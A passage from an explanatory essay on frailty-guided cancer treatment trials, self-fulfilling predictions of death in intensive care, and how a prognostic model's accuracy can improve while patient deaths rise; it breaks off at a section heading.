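A patient can suffer more side effects than others and still gain more from a drug, so side effects alone don't show that frail patients should have lower doses. Doctors may also have shortened frail patients' lives by treating them less. *Bridging Randomized Trial Efficacy and Real‐World Effectiveness in Multiple Myeloma* reports that frail patients are more likely to need dose reductions and to stop treatment early. It also suggests that frailty mainly worsens patients' absolute outcomes, while the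 relative benefit of a treatment may stay much the same.

Suppose 100 robust and 100 frail patients all take the full dose of a drug, and 80 of the robust and 50 of the frail are alive two years later. Nobody knows what a lower dose would have done, and it could have had either of these effects.

| Two-year survival | Robust | Frail |
|---|---|---|
| Full dose | 80% | 50% |
| Lower dose, if the full dose harms frail patients | 70% | 60% |
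| Lower dose, if frailty only marks short survival | 70% | 40% |

A cohort study of these patients would produce only the first row. Frailty would predict death equally well in both cases, even though lowering the dose for frail patients would prevent ten deaths in one case and cause ten additional deaths in the other.

### Two ways to randomise

Researchers can randomise the strategy, giving some patients the usual treatment and others a treatment chosen by frailty. With the figures above, 130 of 200 patients would survive if everyone got the full dose. If frail patients got the lower dose instead, 140 would survive in the first case and 120 in the second. The effect is 10 percentage points among frail patients but only 5 across the whole arm, because robust patients get the same treatment either way.

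A trial of this kind can also overstate the score's value. If the lower dose were better for everyone, the frailty-guided arm would still do better than the usual arm, and the researchers might not notice that lowering every patient's dose would have worked even better.

The alternative is to randomise the dose within each level of frailty, so that some robust and some frail patients get each dose. The trial would then provide all four survival figures needed to calculate the benefit separately for frail and robust people. But it would need about four times as many participants to measure the difference in effect between the groups as precisely as the overall effect. Splitting a trial into two equal groups doubles the variance of each group's estimated effect, and subtracting one effect from the other doubles it again.

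### Choosing lung cancer treatment by assessment

A comprehensive geriatric assessment examines an older person's daily function, memory, nutrition, mobility and other illnesses. The ESOGIA trial, reported in *Use of a Comprehensive Geriatric Assessment for the Management of Elderly Patients*, randomised 494 people aged 70 or over with advanced non-small-cell lung cancer to test whether this assessment could guide their cancer treatment.

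In the standard arm, doctors chose chemotherapy by age and performance status. Patients aged up to 75 with good performance status received carboplatin and a second drug, and the others received docetaxel alone. In the assessment arm, fit patients received the two-drug treatment, vulnerable patients received docetaxel, and frail patients received supportive care, which treats symptoms but not the cancer.

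| Treatment | Standard arm | Assessment arm |
|---|---|---|
| Two drugs | 35.1% | 45.7% |
| Docetaxel alone | 64.9% | 31.3% |
| Supportive care only | 0% | 23.0% |

The assessment led to more intensive treatment for some patients and less for others. A fit 78-year-old would have received only docetaxel in the standard arm but two drugs in the assessment arm, while a frail 72-year-old could have gone from two drugs to none.

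Median survival was 6.4 months in the standard arm and 6.1 in the assessment arm. The hazard ratio was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.1), so neither strategy was clearly better. Chemotherapy could still have helped the frail patients. If going without it had shortened their survival by two months on average, mean survival across the assessment arm would have fallen by only about two weeks, and longer survival among the fit patients who had two drugs could have offset that.

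Side effects were slightly less common in the assessment arm (85.6% against 93.4%), and they caused treatment to fail in 4.8% of patients instead of 11.8%. Some reduction was almost inevitable because nearly a quarter of the arm had no chemotherapy. Better quality of life might have been the best reason to spare frail patients the drugs. The researchers measured it, but the trial's abstract gives no result.

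### Giving oncologists something to act on

In GAP70+, researchers randomised American community cancer practices instead of individual patients. *Effects of a Geriatric Assessment Intervention on Patient-Reported Symptomatic Toxicity* reports that patients could join if they were 70 or over, had an incurable cancer and at least one impairment, not counting the use of many medicines, and were about to start a treatment that causes severe side effects in more than half of patients. Everyone had a geriatric assessment. In the intervention practices, oncologists received a summary of it with recommendations for each patient. In the other practices, oncologists heard only about signs of depression or cognitive impairment.

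The GAIN trial relied more on a dedicated team. According to *Chemotherapy Toxicity in Older Adults Optimized by Geriatric Assessment and Intervention*, it enrolled 613 people aged 65 or over who had solid tumours and were due to start chemotherapy, and assigned twice as many to the intervention as to standard care. Staff with geriatric training, coordinated mainly by nurse practitioners, acted on the problems the assessments found.

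The 2026 review *Geriatric Assessment in Oncology* reports that both interventions reduced severe side effects from chemotherapy. GAP70+ also reduced falls, and in GAIN more patients completed advance directives. Neither trial showed that patients lived longer. Having fewer falls and fewer severe side effects probably makes patients' lives better, but these outcomes are not measurements of quality of life.

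GAIN mostly added support. GAP70+ is harder to classify, because an oncologist who read the recommendations might arrange help at home, start with a gentler regimen, or do both. *Primary Treatment Modification and Treatment Tolerability Among Older Chemotherapy Recipients* later used the trial's data to study patients whose oncologists had modified their treatment from the start. But the oncologists had chosen whose treatment to modify, so this comparison was not randomized. The trial cannot show how much of its success came from less chemotherapy and how much from better care.

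The review also describes two earlier pilot trials, in which oncologists or their teams received assessment results without a structured plan for using them. Side effects did not fall, and patients were no more likely to complete their treatment. Printed survival estimates similarly brought little improvement in the SUPPORT study.

### Setting the dose by a frailty score

The British Myeloma XIV FiTNEss trial came closest to testing a score used to decide how much treatment a patient gets. Between August 2020 and March 2024, it recruited 733 people with newly diagnosed myeloma who could not have a stem cell transplant. All were to take ixazomib, lenalidomide and dexamethasone.

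The protocol, *Frailty-adjusted therapy in Transplant Non-Eligible patients with newly diagnosed Multiple Myeloma*, assigned half of the patients to start at the full dose, which doctors would lower if side effects appeared. The others started at a dose based on their frailty score, which combines age, other illnesses and independence in everyday activities. The trial therefore compared lowering the dose in advance with lowering it in response to side effects. It did not include the added support of GAIN or test leaving treatment out.

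The main outcome was how many patients stopped treatment within 60 days, and the two strategies did not differ significantly. Charlotte Pawlyn, one of the investigators, says in HealthTree's *Is Adjusting Dosing The Right Approach for Frail Myeloma Patients?* (2025) that patients of intermediate fitness seemed to benefit from a lower starting dose. Frail patients who started at a lower dose benefited less, but they did no worse than those who started at the full dose. If the harm from a full dose grew with frailty, the frail group should have gained most. Perhaps many of them stopped for reasons unrelated to the dose, such as another illness. The finding about the intermediate group needs confirmation, because it comes from comparing subgroups in a trial that found no significant difference in its main outcome.

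The survival results were more encouraging. *IMWG Frailty Score-Adjusted Therapy Delivery Reduces the Early Mortality Risk* (Cook, Pawlyn and colleagues, 2024) reported fewer early deaths with adjusted doses, and VJHemOnc's *Results of the UK Myeloma Research Alliance (UK-MRA) Myeloma XIV FiTNEss trial* describes evidence of better overall survival. If that holds up, some patients lived longer on lower doses. But survival was not the main outcome, and adjusted doses were expected to help by keeping patients from stopping treatment early, which did not happen in the trial as a whole.

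*Cost-Effectiveness of Frailty-Adjusted Therapy in Transplant Non-Eligible Patients* (Dawkins, Gkountouras and colleagues, 2024) measured quality-adjusted life years in the 535 patients who were frail or of intermediate fitness. This measure combines length of life with its quality, so a year in full health counts as 1. Over 12 months, adjusted dosing added an estimated 0.02, or about a week of full health. The confidence interval ran from a loss of eight days to a gain of 22.

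Hospital and other secondary care cost more with adjusted dosing (£3,582 per patient against £2,036) because patients spent more unplanned days in hospital. That is an unwelcome result for a strategy meant to spare patients side effects. The extra days may be partly due to more patients on adjusted dosing surviving the first months, and so being alive to be admitted later, but the cost figures alone cannot establish that.

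### Randomising treatment among frail patients

Other myeloma trials are closer to the second design. *A simplified frailty scale predicts outcomes in transplant-ineligible patients* reanalyzed data from the 1,618 patients in a large trial called FIRST who had a recorded performance status, and classed 49% of them as frail. The frail patients had worse survival and more severe side effects, but the differences between the trial's treatments held within each frailty group. We would expect this if frailty predicted worse outcomes without changing how well a treatment works. However, the researchers classified frailty only after the trial, and trials tend to attract the healthier frail patients.

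The IFM2017-03 trial enrolled only older, frail people. The control group received lenalidomide with continuous dexamethasone, a steroid. The other group received lenalidomide and a newer drug, daratumumab, with dexamethasone for only the first two cycles. OncLive reports that the median time before the cancer progressed or the patient died was 53.4 months with the new combination and 22.5 months in the control group. Because the trial cut back one drug and added another, it cannot show the effect of reducing the steroid alone. It does show that frail patients can benefit greatly from an extra effective drug, which they would not have received under a rule that gave frail people fewer drugs.

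A lighter schedule can also work about as well as a heavier one. *Frailty-Guided Treatment Strategy for Newly Diagnosed Patients With Myeloma* (Dixon, 2021) describes a trial of 199 patients of intermediate fitness. Some took lenalidomide and dexamethasone continuously, while the others stopped dexamethasone after nine cycles and continued on less lenalidomide. Survival was similar, although a trial with about 100 people in each arm could miss a moderate difference.

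The label "frail" covers different kinds of patient. *Frail subgroups determine heterogeneous outcomes in older patients with NDMM* points out that the myeloma score classes some people as frail only because they are over 80, and others because of impairments or illnesses. Lowering the dose for both groups treats a vigorous 81-year-old like a 70-year-old who cannot dress alone. A new British trial, iFIT, may help. ISRCTN's *Personalising treatment for myeloma patients based on initial response to NHS treatment* (2026) lists it as recruiting patients who would otherwise have daratumumab, lenalidomide and dexamethasone, the standard NHS treatment. FiTNEss used a different combination, so its results may not carry over to the drugs British patients now take.

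### More intensive care for people over 75

The ICE-CUB 2 trial tested offering older people more treatment rather than less. *Effect of Systematic Intensive Care Unit Triage on Long-term Mortality* (Guidet, Leblanc and colleagues, 2017) describes the trial, which randomised 24 French hospitals and enrolled 3,036 critically ill people aged 75 or over. In 11 hospitals, emergency and intensive care doctors were to recommend intensive care for every patient in the trial, and an intensive care doctor had to see each one at the bedside. The other 13 continued as usual. In both groups the doctors made the final decision.

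| | Systematic admission | Usual practice | Relative risk after adjustment (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered intensive care | 61% | 34% | 1.68 (1.54 to 1.82) |
| Died in hospital | 30% | 21% | 1.18 (1.03 to 1.33) |
| Died within six months | 45% | 39% | 1.05 (0.96 to 1.14) |
| Became more dependent in at least one daily activity | 68% | 60% | 1.02 (0.99 to 1.05) |

The raw death rate was higher in the hospitals promoting intensive care admission. However, doctors knew their hospital's strategy when they enrolled patients, and these hospitals enrolled sicker people, with more shock and coma. After adjustment for illness and other differences, deaths at six months no longer differed significantly. Physical quality of life was almost identical, and the advantage in mental quality of life was too small to matter to patients.

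The extra deaths in hospital remained significant after adjustment. Guidet and colleagues suggest that admission may have prompted earlier discussions about withdrawing life support, but they did not collect data on withdrawals.

The trial is less conclusive about the benefit of intensive care than it looks. After adjustment, the programme put about 24 more patients in every 100 into intensive care. Its effect on deaths within six months could plausibly have been anything from two fewer per 100 patients to six more. If the programme affected survival only through those extra admissions, the result is compatible with anything from saving about eight lives to losing 25 for every 100 extra people admitted. The trial also provides no evidence against intensive care for the third of patients whom doctors would have admitted anyway.

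The trial also did not test frailty. It excluded people who had active cancer, were severely wasted or depended on others for more than two of six basic activities. Citing it as evidence against intensive care for frail patients means extrapolating from people with a median age of 85 who were mostly living independently.

Some patients outside intensive care went to an intermediate care unit and others to an ordinary ward. *Impact on 6-month outcomes of hospital trajectory in critically ill older patients* found that 31% of those who went to intermediate care died within six months, compared with 44% in intensive care and 45% on ordinary wards. After adjustment, patients on ordinary wards still did worse than those in intermediate care, while outcomes in intensive and intermediate care did not differ significantly. Doctors chose where each patient went, so unmeasured differences between patients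 could explain some of these results, but they suggest that hospitals should be careful about what they offer in place of intensive care.

The programme may also have changed what patients wanted. Among the patients doctors asked, 88% favoured intensive care in the hospitals promoting it, compared with 66% in the other hospitals.

### Guidelines and untested scores

American guidelines already recommend care guided by frailty, according to OncLive's account of the Dana-Farber study. UCSF's *Two New Guides Released to Help Older Patients with Cancer* (2026) announced new treatment guidelines for older adults from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of cancer centres. The evidence for this advice has improved. When the ESOGIA results were published, the editorial *Is there really a role for the comprehensive geriatric assessment* noted that guidelines encouraged assessment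 mainly on the basis of retrospective studies, and that no instrument had improved the choice of treatment. GAP70+ and GAIN now give good reason to assess older patients and act on the findings, but much less reason to withhold a treatment because a score is high.

An AI estimate that nobody has used to assign treatment in a trial has weaker support than any of these strategies. FaceAge's link to survival is the same kind of evidence as the Dana-Farber study. The success of geriatric assessment doesn't show that FaceAge would work as well, because a new score would select different patients. Even the three established tools in the Dana-Farber study did not always class the same patients as frail.

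An assessment also identifies treatable problems, such as poor nutrition or a risk of falls, which an apparent age of 81 does not reveal. A doctor who has only that number can change the dose or decide against treatment, which are the responses with the least support from the trials.

Developers could begin without a new trial by sorting the participants in earlier randomised trials by their model's score, as researchers did with frailty in FIRST. Those trials are more likely to have kept the blood tests and diagnoses that some models use than the photographs of each patient's face that others need. A model that passed would still need a trial in the clinic, because doctors may not use its score as its developers intended.

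## Whether predictions of death have made themselves true

Doctors in intensive care have acted on forecasts of death for decades, so life support is the best place to look for self-fulfilling predictions. Most patients who depend on a ventilator die soon after doctors withdraw it, and doctors then cannot find out whether the forecast was wrong.

*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* gives the example of Hans, a 62-year-old who is unconscious after a cardiac arrest. Tests suggest severe brain damage, his doctors and family agree to stop life support, and he dies. The decision may well have been reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody can learn from the error, because his death seems to confirm the prognosis.

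Suppose doctors judge 100 patients hopeless, but ten of them would survive if treatment continued. If the doctors continue treatment, 90 patients die and the doctors can see that they were wrong about ten. If they stop it, all 100 die and the forecast looks perfect. A model trained on the records of those 100 deaths would predict that similar patients had no chance of survival, and doctors who trusted it would stop treatment even more readily.

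### The Riyadh program

The Riyadh Intensive Care Program was an early attempt to identify by computer the patients who would die despite treatment. Chang, Jacobs and Lee (1988) describe in *Predicting outcome among intensive care unit patients using computerised trend analysis* how they built it at a military hospital in Saudi Arabia. Each day they calculated every patient's APACHE II score, which rises as blood pressure, blood chemistry, consciousness and other signs depart from normal. They then increased the score for patients whose major organs had failed:

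organ failure score = APACHE II score × (1 + organ failure coefficient)

The coefficient ranged from 0.022 on the first day of one organ's failure to 0.1 after several days of failure in three or more organs. The program predicted death if the adjusted score was above 35 on the first day, or if it was between 31 and 35 and had not fallen by more than 2.5 points the next day. It also predicted death if the score later rose by more than 2.5 points in a day to above 27, or rose more slowly to above 35. It made no prediction for other patients.

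Small changes in score could change the prediction. If a patient with two failed organs has an APACHE II score of 23 on the first day and 26 on the second, the adjusted score rises from 24.2 to 27.7, and the program predicts death.

Chang and colleagues chose these limits to fit 100 patients and tested them on the next 210, of whom 72 died. The program predicted 37 of those deaths and did not predict death for anyone who survived. The doctors did not use its predictions to withdraw treatment. They used the program only once during the study, to justify continuing full treatment for a patient whom clinicians had judged hopeless, and the patient survived.

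The researchers put the long-term risk of a false prediction at 1.4%. They used the "rule of three", which holds that if an error has not occurred in *n* cases, its true rate is probably no higher than 3/*n*, and they took *n* to be all 210 patients. But a family that has just heard a prediction of death needs to know how often such predictions are wrong, and the program had made only 37 of them. The limit for those 37 predictions is 3/37, or about 8%.

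Chang and colleagues knew the objection that a prediction of death could fulfil itself if doctors acted on it. They replied that doctors already withdrew treatment on their own judgement, that those decisions were "just as self-fulfilling", and that nobody could measure their accuracy. The team then tried to measure it in *Accuracy of decisions to withdraw therapy in critically ill patients* (Chang, Lee and Jacobs, 1989). Two doctors and the unit's senior nurses noted each day which patients they expected to die, and nobody acted on the answers. Between 7.7% and 16.7% of their predictions of death were wrong, while the program made no false predictions. This is a fair argument for the program if it was equally accurate elsewhere.

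### Counting errors at Guy's Hospital

The largest test took place at Guy's Hospital in London. Atkinson (1994) reports in *Identification of futility in intensive-care* that the program predicted death for 137 of 3,600 patients, and 131 of the 137 died within 90 days of discharge. Two of the other six died later, and four were still alive with a good quality of life. The program identified fewer than a quarter of the patients who died.

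Doctors at Guy's seem not to have acted on these predictions. Atkinson describes what the algorithm could do "if used prospectively". *Outcome prediction for the individual patient in the ICU* (Chang and Bihari, 1994) estimates the possible savings by assuming that treatment had stopped on the day of the prediction, an assumption that would have been unnecessary if treatment had really stopped then.

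The researchers could count six errors only because treatment had continued. If doctors had stopped it after each prediction, all 137 patients would probably have died. The program would have seemed 100% accurate, and nobody would have known that four of the patients could have recovered.

Even six may be too few, because doctors who never saw a prediction could still see the failing organs behind it and may have withdrawn treatment from some of the 137 on their own judgement. Half of the group died within two days of the prediction, which is consistent with either severe illness or early withdrawal of treatment. When Chang and Bihari's team validated the program on 831 other patients, they hid its output from the clinicians and again found no false predictions of death. Hiding a prediction stops it from influencing care, but doctors can still make a death more likely by withdrawing treatment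 from a patient they expect to die.

Other hospitals found more errors. In *The Riyadh Intensive Care Program applied to a mortality analysis* (1992), Jacobs, Arnold and colleagues applied the program retrospectively to the records of 1,155 patients, so its predictions could not have affected anyone's care. The program identified about 31 of the 209 deaths and made three false predictions of death, so about one in 11 of its predictions of death was wrong. The false predictions came late in the series, and Jacobs and colleagues suggest that a change in antibiotic policy may explain them. If so, treatment had improved and the program's limits had become too pessimistic.

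A test of the simpler version, which used APACHE II scores without the adjustment for organ failure, went much worse, though that version had also made no false predictions in Riyadh. *Use of daily Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation (APACHE) II scores* applied it to 3,350 admissions at four university-affiliated units. The survival rates among patients who met its three criteria for certain death were 31%, 38% and 52%. Chang and colleagues had warned that other units might need higher limits, partly because they had scored patients' consciousness cautiously. Another possible reason is that doctors in one unit may give up sooner on patients with high scores. If none of those patients survive, the unit's records make the limit look certain.

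### The "death computer"

In August 1994, David Bihari, the director of intensive care at Guy's, said on BBC television that the program would help his staff "identify those patients who should have their treatment stopped". He blamed budget cuts. The software showed a coffin beside the name of any patient predicted to die within 90 days. According to The Independent's *'Death by computer' proposition dismissed*, the hospital trust replied that the computer was for audit only and that Bihari had no authority to use it for clinical decisions. Gilbert Park, who ran intensive care at Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge, said the program's developers had intended it only for audit. But in 1988 Chang and colleagues had proposed using it to help decide whether to continue or withdraw treatment.

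Bihari replied in a letter, *Computers do not decide to stop life support*, that doctors and families would make the decisions. He acknowledged that of the patients whose deaths the program predicted, one in 20 would survive to leave hospital. He also argued that it would be unethical to ignore the information, because perhaps one in four patients referred to intensive care could not get a bed. Another doctor at the trust suggested in a letter to The Independent, *Computerised predictions of mortality*, that the threat may have been meant to draw attention to the cuts.

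A similar dispute followed in Germany, where critics called the program a "death computer" and objected most to its use of costs. Fischer, Brothers and colleagues (2016) recount in *Clinical decision-making and secondary findings in systems medicine* that confidence in the program fell after other researchers found that up to 41% of patients predicted to die survived. They also quote René Chang's advice that doctors who received such a prediction should check the data for errors, try any remaining treatment that might make a substantial difference, and discuss withdrawal only if the patient did not improve. A hospital that followed this advice would have discovered some of the false predictions, but not those about patients who needed longer to recover.

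### Bleeding in the brain

*Withdrawal of support in intracerebral hemorrhage may lead to self-fulfilling prophecies* (Becker, 2001) provides some of the earliest evidence that doctors' pessimism can be self-fulfilling. Of 87 patients with intracerebral haemorrhage, a type of stroke in which a blood vessel bursts inside the brain, 30 died, 23 of them after doctors withdrew support. When the researchers added withdrawal to a statistical model of patients' outcomes, every other factor lost its predictive value.

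Becker concludes that the level of medical support is the most important predictor of the outcome, but the model alone cannot establish this. Withdrawal almost always leads to death, and doctors choose it for the patients they think are worst off, so it could displace the other factors in the model even if all 23 patients had been beyond saving. Becker's survey of neurologists and neurosurgeons is more direct evidence of excessive pessimism. According to *Full medical support for intracerebral hemorrhage* (Morgenstern, Zahuranec and colleagues, 2015), the researchers showed clinicians cases of patients who had done better than expected, without revealing the outcomes, and the clinicians generally saw no hope of a good result.

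Morgenstern and colleagues also cite a large study of Californian hospitals. In hospitals that wrote more do-not-resuscitate orders on the first day, even patients without one were more likely to die. Such orders are supposed to rule out only resuscitation, but these hospitals may have treated everyone with a brain haemorrhage less intensively.

Morgenstern's study followed 109 patients at five American hospitals, all with reduced consciousness and no plan to limit treatment in the first five days. The researchers compared deaths with those expected from the ICH Score, which gives points for a large haemorrhage, low consciousness, blood in the brain's ventricles, bleeding low in the brain, and an age of 80 or more. A 62-year-old who is unconscious but not in the deepest coma, with a large haemorrhage that has reached the ventricles, scores 3, which corresponds to a 72% risk of dying within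 30 days.

The score predicted about 55 deaths within 30 days among the 109 patients (50%), but 22 patients died (20%). After 90 days, the researchers knew the outcomes of 107 patients.

| Outcome after 90 days | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Able to walk without help, or better | 29.9% |
| Moderately severe disability | 21.5% |
| Bedridden, incontinent and dependent for all daily activities | 21.5% |
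| Died | 27.1% |

About nine of the 32 patients in the best group had started with an ICH Score of 3 or 4, for which the predicted death rates were 72% and 97%.

The estimate that withdrawal causes 30 deaths in every 100 such patients is unreliable because it assumes that the ICH Score correctly predicts what would have happened to these people under ordinary care. The score was more than ten years old, and intensive care had improved since then. The study also left out 148 patients with early do-not-resuscitate orders, who were older and less conscious than those who took part. The score accounts for some of this difference, but not for anything it doesn't measure. However, 17 of the 109 patients moved to comfort care later in their hospital stay, so the study's death rate may be higher than it would have been with continued treatment. Morgenstern and colleagues acknowledge that their result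 may be a "best case scenario".

Cardiovascular Business' *Maintaining life support in ICH patients may lead to more recoveries* reports that Seattle researchers started with 590 patients and compared those whose doctors had withdrawn life support with similar patients who stayed on it. According to Physician's Weekly, more than a third of the patients taken off life support might eventually have regained an acceptable level of function if they had stayed on it.

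Some evidence also comes from a hospital that changed its practice. Minhas, Sammut-Powell and colleagues (2021) report in *Are do-not-resuscitate orders associated with limitations of care beyond their intended purpose* that survival improved markedly after their centre introduced a package of early care for brain haemorrhage. They attributed the improvement to fewer do-not-resuscitate orders in the first 24 hours. The package changed other things too, so the fall in orders may partly reflect better treatment.

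This pessimism especially affects frail patients. *Clinicians' Perceptions of the Appropriateness of Neurocritical Care* describes evidence that staff often expect little benefit from treating people who seem "frail" on admission, and limit treatment early even though some of these patients might have had an acceptable outcome. A model trained on these patients' records would attribute some deaths to frailty when early limits on treatment had caused them.

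### Cardiac arrest

After a cardiac arrest, doctors often have to judge whether a comatose patient will wake up. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked experts to estimate what would have happened if treatment had continued. The researchers examined the records of 2,391 patients treated at one American centre between 2010 and 2022. For 1,431 of them, the outcome with full treatment was uncertain. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of these patients because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The other 564 had died of organ failure or another arrest, and the researchers included them because doctors might have held back some treatments.

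Groups of three or four experts, from a pool of 38, reviewed each case with the original brain scans and recordings. Each expert then estimated the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving hospital alive.

| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert put it this high | All experts put it this high |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 63.8% of patients | 15.9% |
| 5% or more | 31.0% | 4.9% |
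| 10% or more | 14.2% | 1.3% |

The study's main finding is that 913 patients, or 64%, had some chance of recovery. The median estimate was below 1%, so the finding does not mean that 64% of the deaths were avoidable. If each of the 913 had a 1% chance, about nine would have recovered, although experts rated some patients' chances much higher.

The estimates also depend on how well the experts can judge what would have happened with longer support. They knew that the patients had died, which may have made death seem more inevitable. They had also worked in hospitals where doctors routinely withdraw treatment from patients like these, so they may never have seen how such patients do when support continues. Experts from the hospital that had treated the patients gave lower estimates than outsiders did. In almost half the cases, the experts disagreed about whether the chance was above or below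 1%.

The timing of withdrawal is a stronger reason for concern. Half of the withdrawals for a poor neurological outlook took place within 76 hours of the arrest. A quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake up. Some of these patients might have died if their doctors had withdrawn treatment as early.

Other evidence suggests that careful testing can identify many patients who will not recover. A German hospital kept some patients on life support despite poor test results, usually after at least a week of observation. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* reports that the hospital followed those discharged in a coma or an unresponsive state and found no unexpected late recoveries. This is the right kind of check because treatment continued after the forecast, but it covered only a subset of patients.

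*Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* cites a large study in which European guidelines produced no false predictions of a poor outcome when any two kinds of test agreed. But in the hospital it studied, doctors limited treatment early for about a third of the patients whose test results were inconclusive. The risk of a self-fulfilling prediction is probably greatest for patients with inconclusive results.

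### Traumatic brain injury

Doctors and families also often decide whether to withdraw life support within days of a severe head injury. *Brain injured patients may be taken off life support too soon* (Harvard Gazette, 2024) describes an analysis of 1,392 intensive-care patients at 18 trauma centres, all from TRACK-TBI, a long-running American study of people with brain injuries. The researchers used facts such as age, injury and social circumstances to estimate how likely doctors were to withdraw life support from each patient. They then matched patients who had died after withdrawal with patients who had been about as likely to be taken off life support but had stayed on it.

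*Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Sanders, 2024) reports on 90 patients who died after withdrawal, which took place within three days of injury for more than 30% of them. The researchers matched 80 of them with similar patients whose treatment continued. They were able to follow 56 of these matched patients for six months, and 31 died. More than 30% of the survivors regained at least partial independence. On these figures, about 45 in every 100 patients would have survived with continued treatment, and roughly 14 would have become at least partly independent.

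These estimates depend on how well the patients were matched. When doctors continued treating a patient who had an estimated 60% chance of withdrawal, they may have noticed an encouraging sign, such as a slight movement, that the database did not record. The matched patients would then have been healthier than those who died, and the estimates would be too high. Ten of the 90 patients, the oldest and most severely injured, had no match. Even among the matched patients, death or severe disability was common when the probability of withdrawal was high.

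However, matching cannot easily explain away how late some patients recover. UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026) describes a study of TRACK-TBI patients at one Pittsburgh centre. More than a third of those who were fully dependent three months after injury were at least partly independent by two years. Shawn Eagle, who led the study, said that patients who recover well often do not follow commands until close to two weeks after injury, while American doctors often withdraw treatment within three days. Some patients later lived independently even though a widely used prognostic model had predicted a high risk of death or severe disability for them.

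Waiting longer would prevent some of these mistakes. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* reports that the Neurocritical Care Society recommends delaying the decision for at least 72 hours. The review also mentions patients who survived and recovered well after doctors delayed a planned withdrawal to arrange organ donation. These cases are too few to show how often such mistakes happen, but they are hard to dismiss because the doctors had already decided to stop treatment.

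### Extremely premature infants

Babies born at 22 or 23 weeks of pregnancy almost never survive without intensive treatment, and hospitals differ in how willing they are to try it. Suppose two hospitals each deliver 100 such babies. One treats 80 and the other treats 20. At both hospitals, 30% of the treated babies survive and none of the untreated babies do. The combined records would then show 30 survivors among 200 babies, or 15%. A doctor who withheld treatment because 15% seemed too low would be relying on a figure that is half the survival rate with treatment, because other doctors did not treat half the babies.

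A later American calculator avoids this by estimating outcomes from infants who received active treatment. In the example, it would give the correct figure of 30%. Untreated infants almost never live, so that figure is also close to how much treatment raises the chance of survival.

The correction does not remove the effect of doctors' choices. A hospital that treats only 20 babies in 100 probably picks the strongest, so its results may overstate a weaker baby's chances. Doctors may also start treatment and withdraw it a few days later because they expect a poor outcome, and any resulting deaths still count as deaths despite treatment. Hospitals that treat more of these babies may also become better at it, so an average across hospitals may be too low for some and too high for others.

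Morgenstern's study suggests that the same approach could improve forecasts for adults with brain haemorrhages. It would be harder to apply to a frail person with cancer or pneumonia, because doctors may give such a patient a lower dose, skip a scan or call the intensive care team later without anyone recording that treatment was limited.

### Withdrawals that may have been right

Doctors withdraw treatment because of patients' wishes as well as forecasts. *Treatment-Limiting Decisions in Patients with Spontaneous Intracerebral Hemorrhage* points out that the wishes of patients and families can support the medical assessment or contradict it. If a woman has always said that she would not want to live in a nursing home, her death after withdrawal is not a prediction error. To allow for this in part, Elmer's team excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment solely because of an advance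 directive, and Morgenstern's excluded people who would have refused aggressive treatment for any severe illness. But records rarely show how much a family's decision depended on the patient's values and how much on the doctor's forecast.

The best evidence that doctors can judge withdrawal well comes from *Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Therapy in Patients With Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Weimer, Nowacki and Frontera, 2016). The study followed 383 people with various kinds of bleeding inside the skull, 26 of whom died after doctors withdrew life support. Using models built from the patients who received full treatment throughout, the researchers estimated that the typical patient among the 26 would, with full treatment, have had a 35% chance of dying in hospital but a 98% chance of being dead or severely disabled a year later.

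If these patients had been fully treated, a forecast of death in hospital would usually have been wrong, and withdrawing treatment would have made it come true. But a forecast of death or severe disability would nearly always have been right. Weimer and colleagues therefore suggest that withdrawal may not have been a self-fulfilling prophecy. That is reasonable if the doctors were predicting disability, although the estimate rests on 26 patients and on the assumption that they resembled the fully treated patients in all relevant ways.

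TRACK-TBI's researchers emphasise the opposite possibility. Medical Xpress' *New study shows recovery potential in patients with traumatic brain injury* (2024) quotes their conclusion that a lifetime in a vegetative state or with the most severe disability "is not a common outcome". However, TRACK-TBI and Weimer's group studied different injuries, and Weimer's patients may have been the most clearly hopeless in their hospital.

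In the survey of seriously ill people described earlier, about three quarters said they would refuse treatment if it left them with severe functional impairment. Such a person might accept treatment after a haemorrhage for a 30% chance of walking again, but not for a 2% chance. Following the patient's wishes therefore depends on an accurate forecast. If past withdrawals of treatment have made the forecast too pessimistic, the family may refuse treatment that the patient would have wanted.

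## How to tell whether a deployed model helps or harms

Using a prognostic model can lead to more deaths even while its ranking accuracy stays the same or improves. Hospitals are commonly advised to keep checking how well a model predicts once it is in use, but Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved in the journal *Patterns* in 2025 that this check can miss serious harm.

Their example extends the earlier case of palliative radiotherapy, in which an accurate survival model leads doctors to withhold treatment from the patients it helps most, those with fast-growing tumours. A medical centre that used to treat everyone starts treating only patients with slow-growing tumours. Patients with fast-growing tumours now die sooner, which widens the survival gap between the two groups, so the model ranks patients by survival more accurately than before.

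The example is hypothetical, but the centre's rule is based on real reasoning. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, are specifically meant to prevent overtreatment of patients with a poor outlook.

### Twenty more deaths and a better AUC

The earlier example of 100 robust and 100 frail patients can show how this happens. Suppose the hospital used to give the drug to everyone. A model trained on its records correctly predicts 75% survival for robust patients and 50% for frail ones. The hospital then treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 60%. Frail patients no longer get the drug, and their survival falls to 30%.

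| | Everyone treated | Only robust patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| Robust patients who survive | 75 | 75 |
| Frail patients who survive | 50 | 30 |
| Robust patients who die | 25 | 25 |
| Frail patients who die | 50 | 70 |
| All deaths | 75 | 95 |

When a model has only two possible scores, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that the AUC, with a tie counting as half, reduces to a simple average:

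AUC = ½ × (share of survivors who are robust) + ½ × (share of deaths that are frail patients)

- Everyone treated: ½ × 75/125 + ½ × 50/75 = 0.63
- Only robust patients treated: ½ × 75/105 + ½ × 70/95 = 0.73

A hospital that tracked only the AUC would record a clear improvement. That improvement comes entirely from the 20 extra deaths, all among the people the model had ranked lowest.

### When a rising AUC means harm

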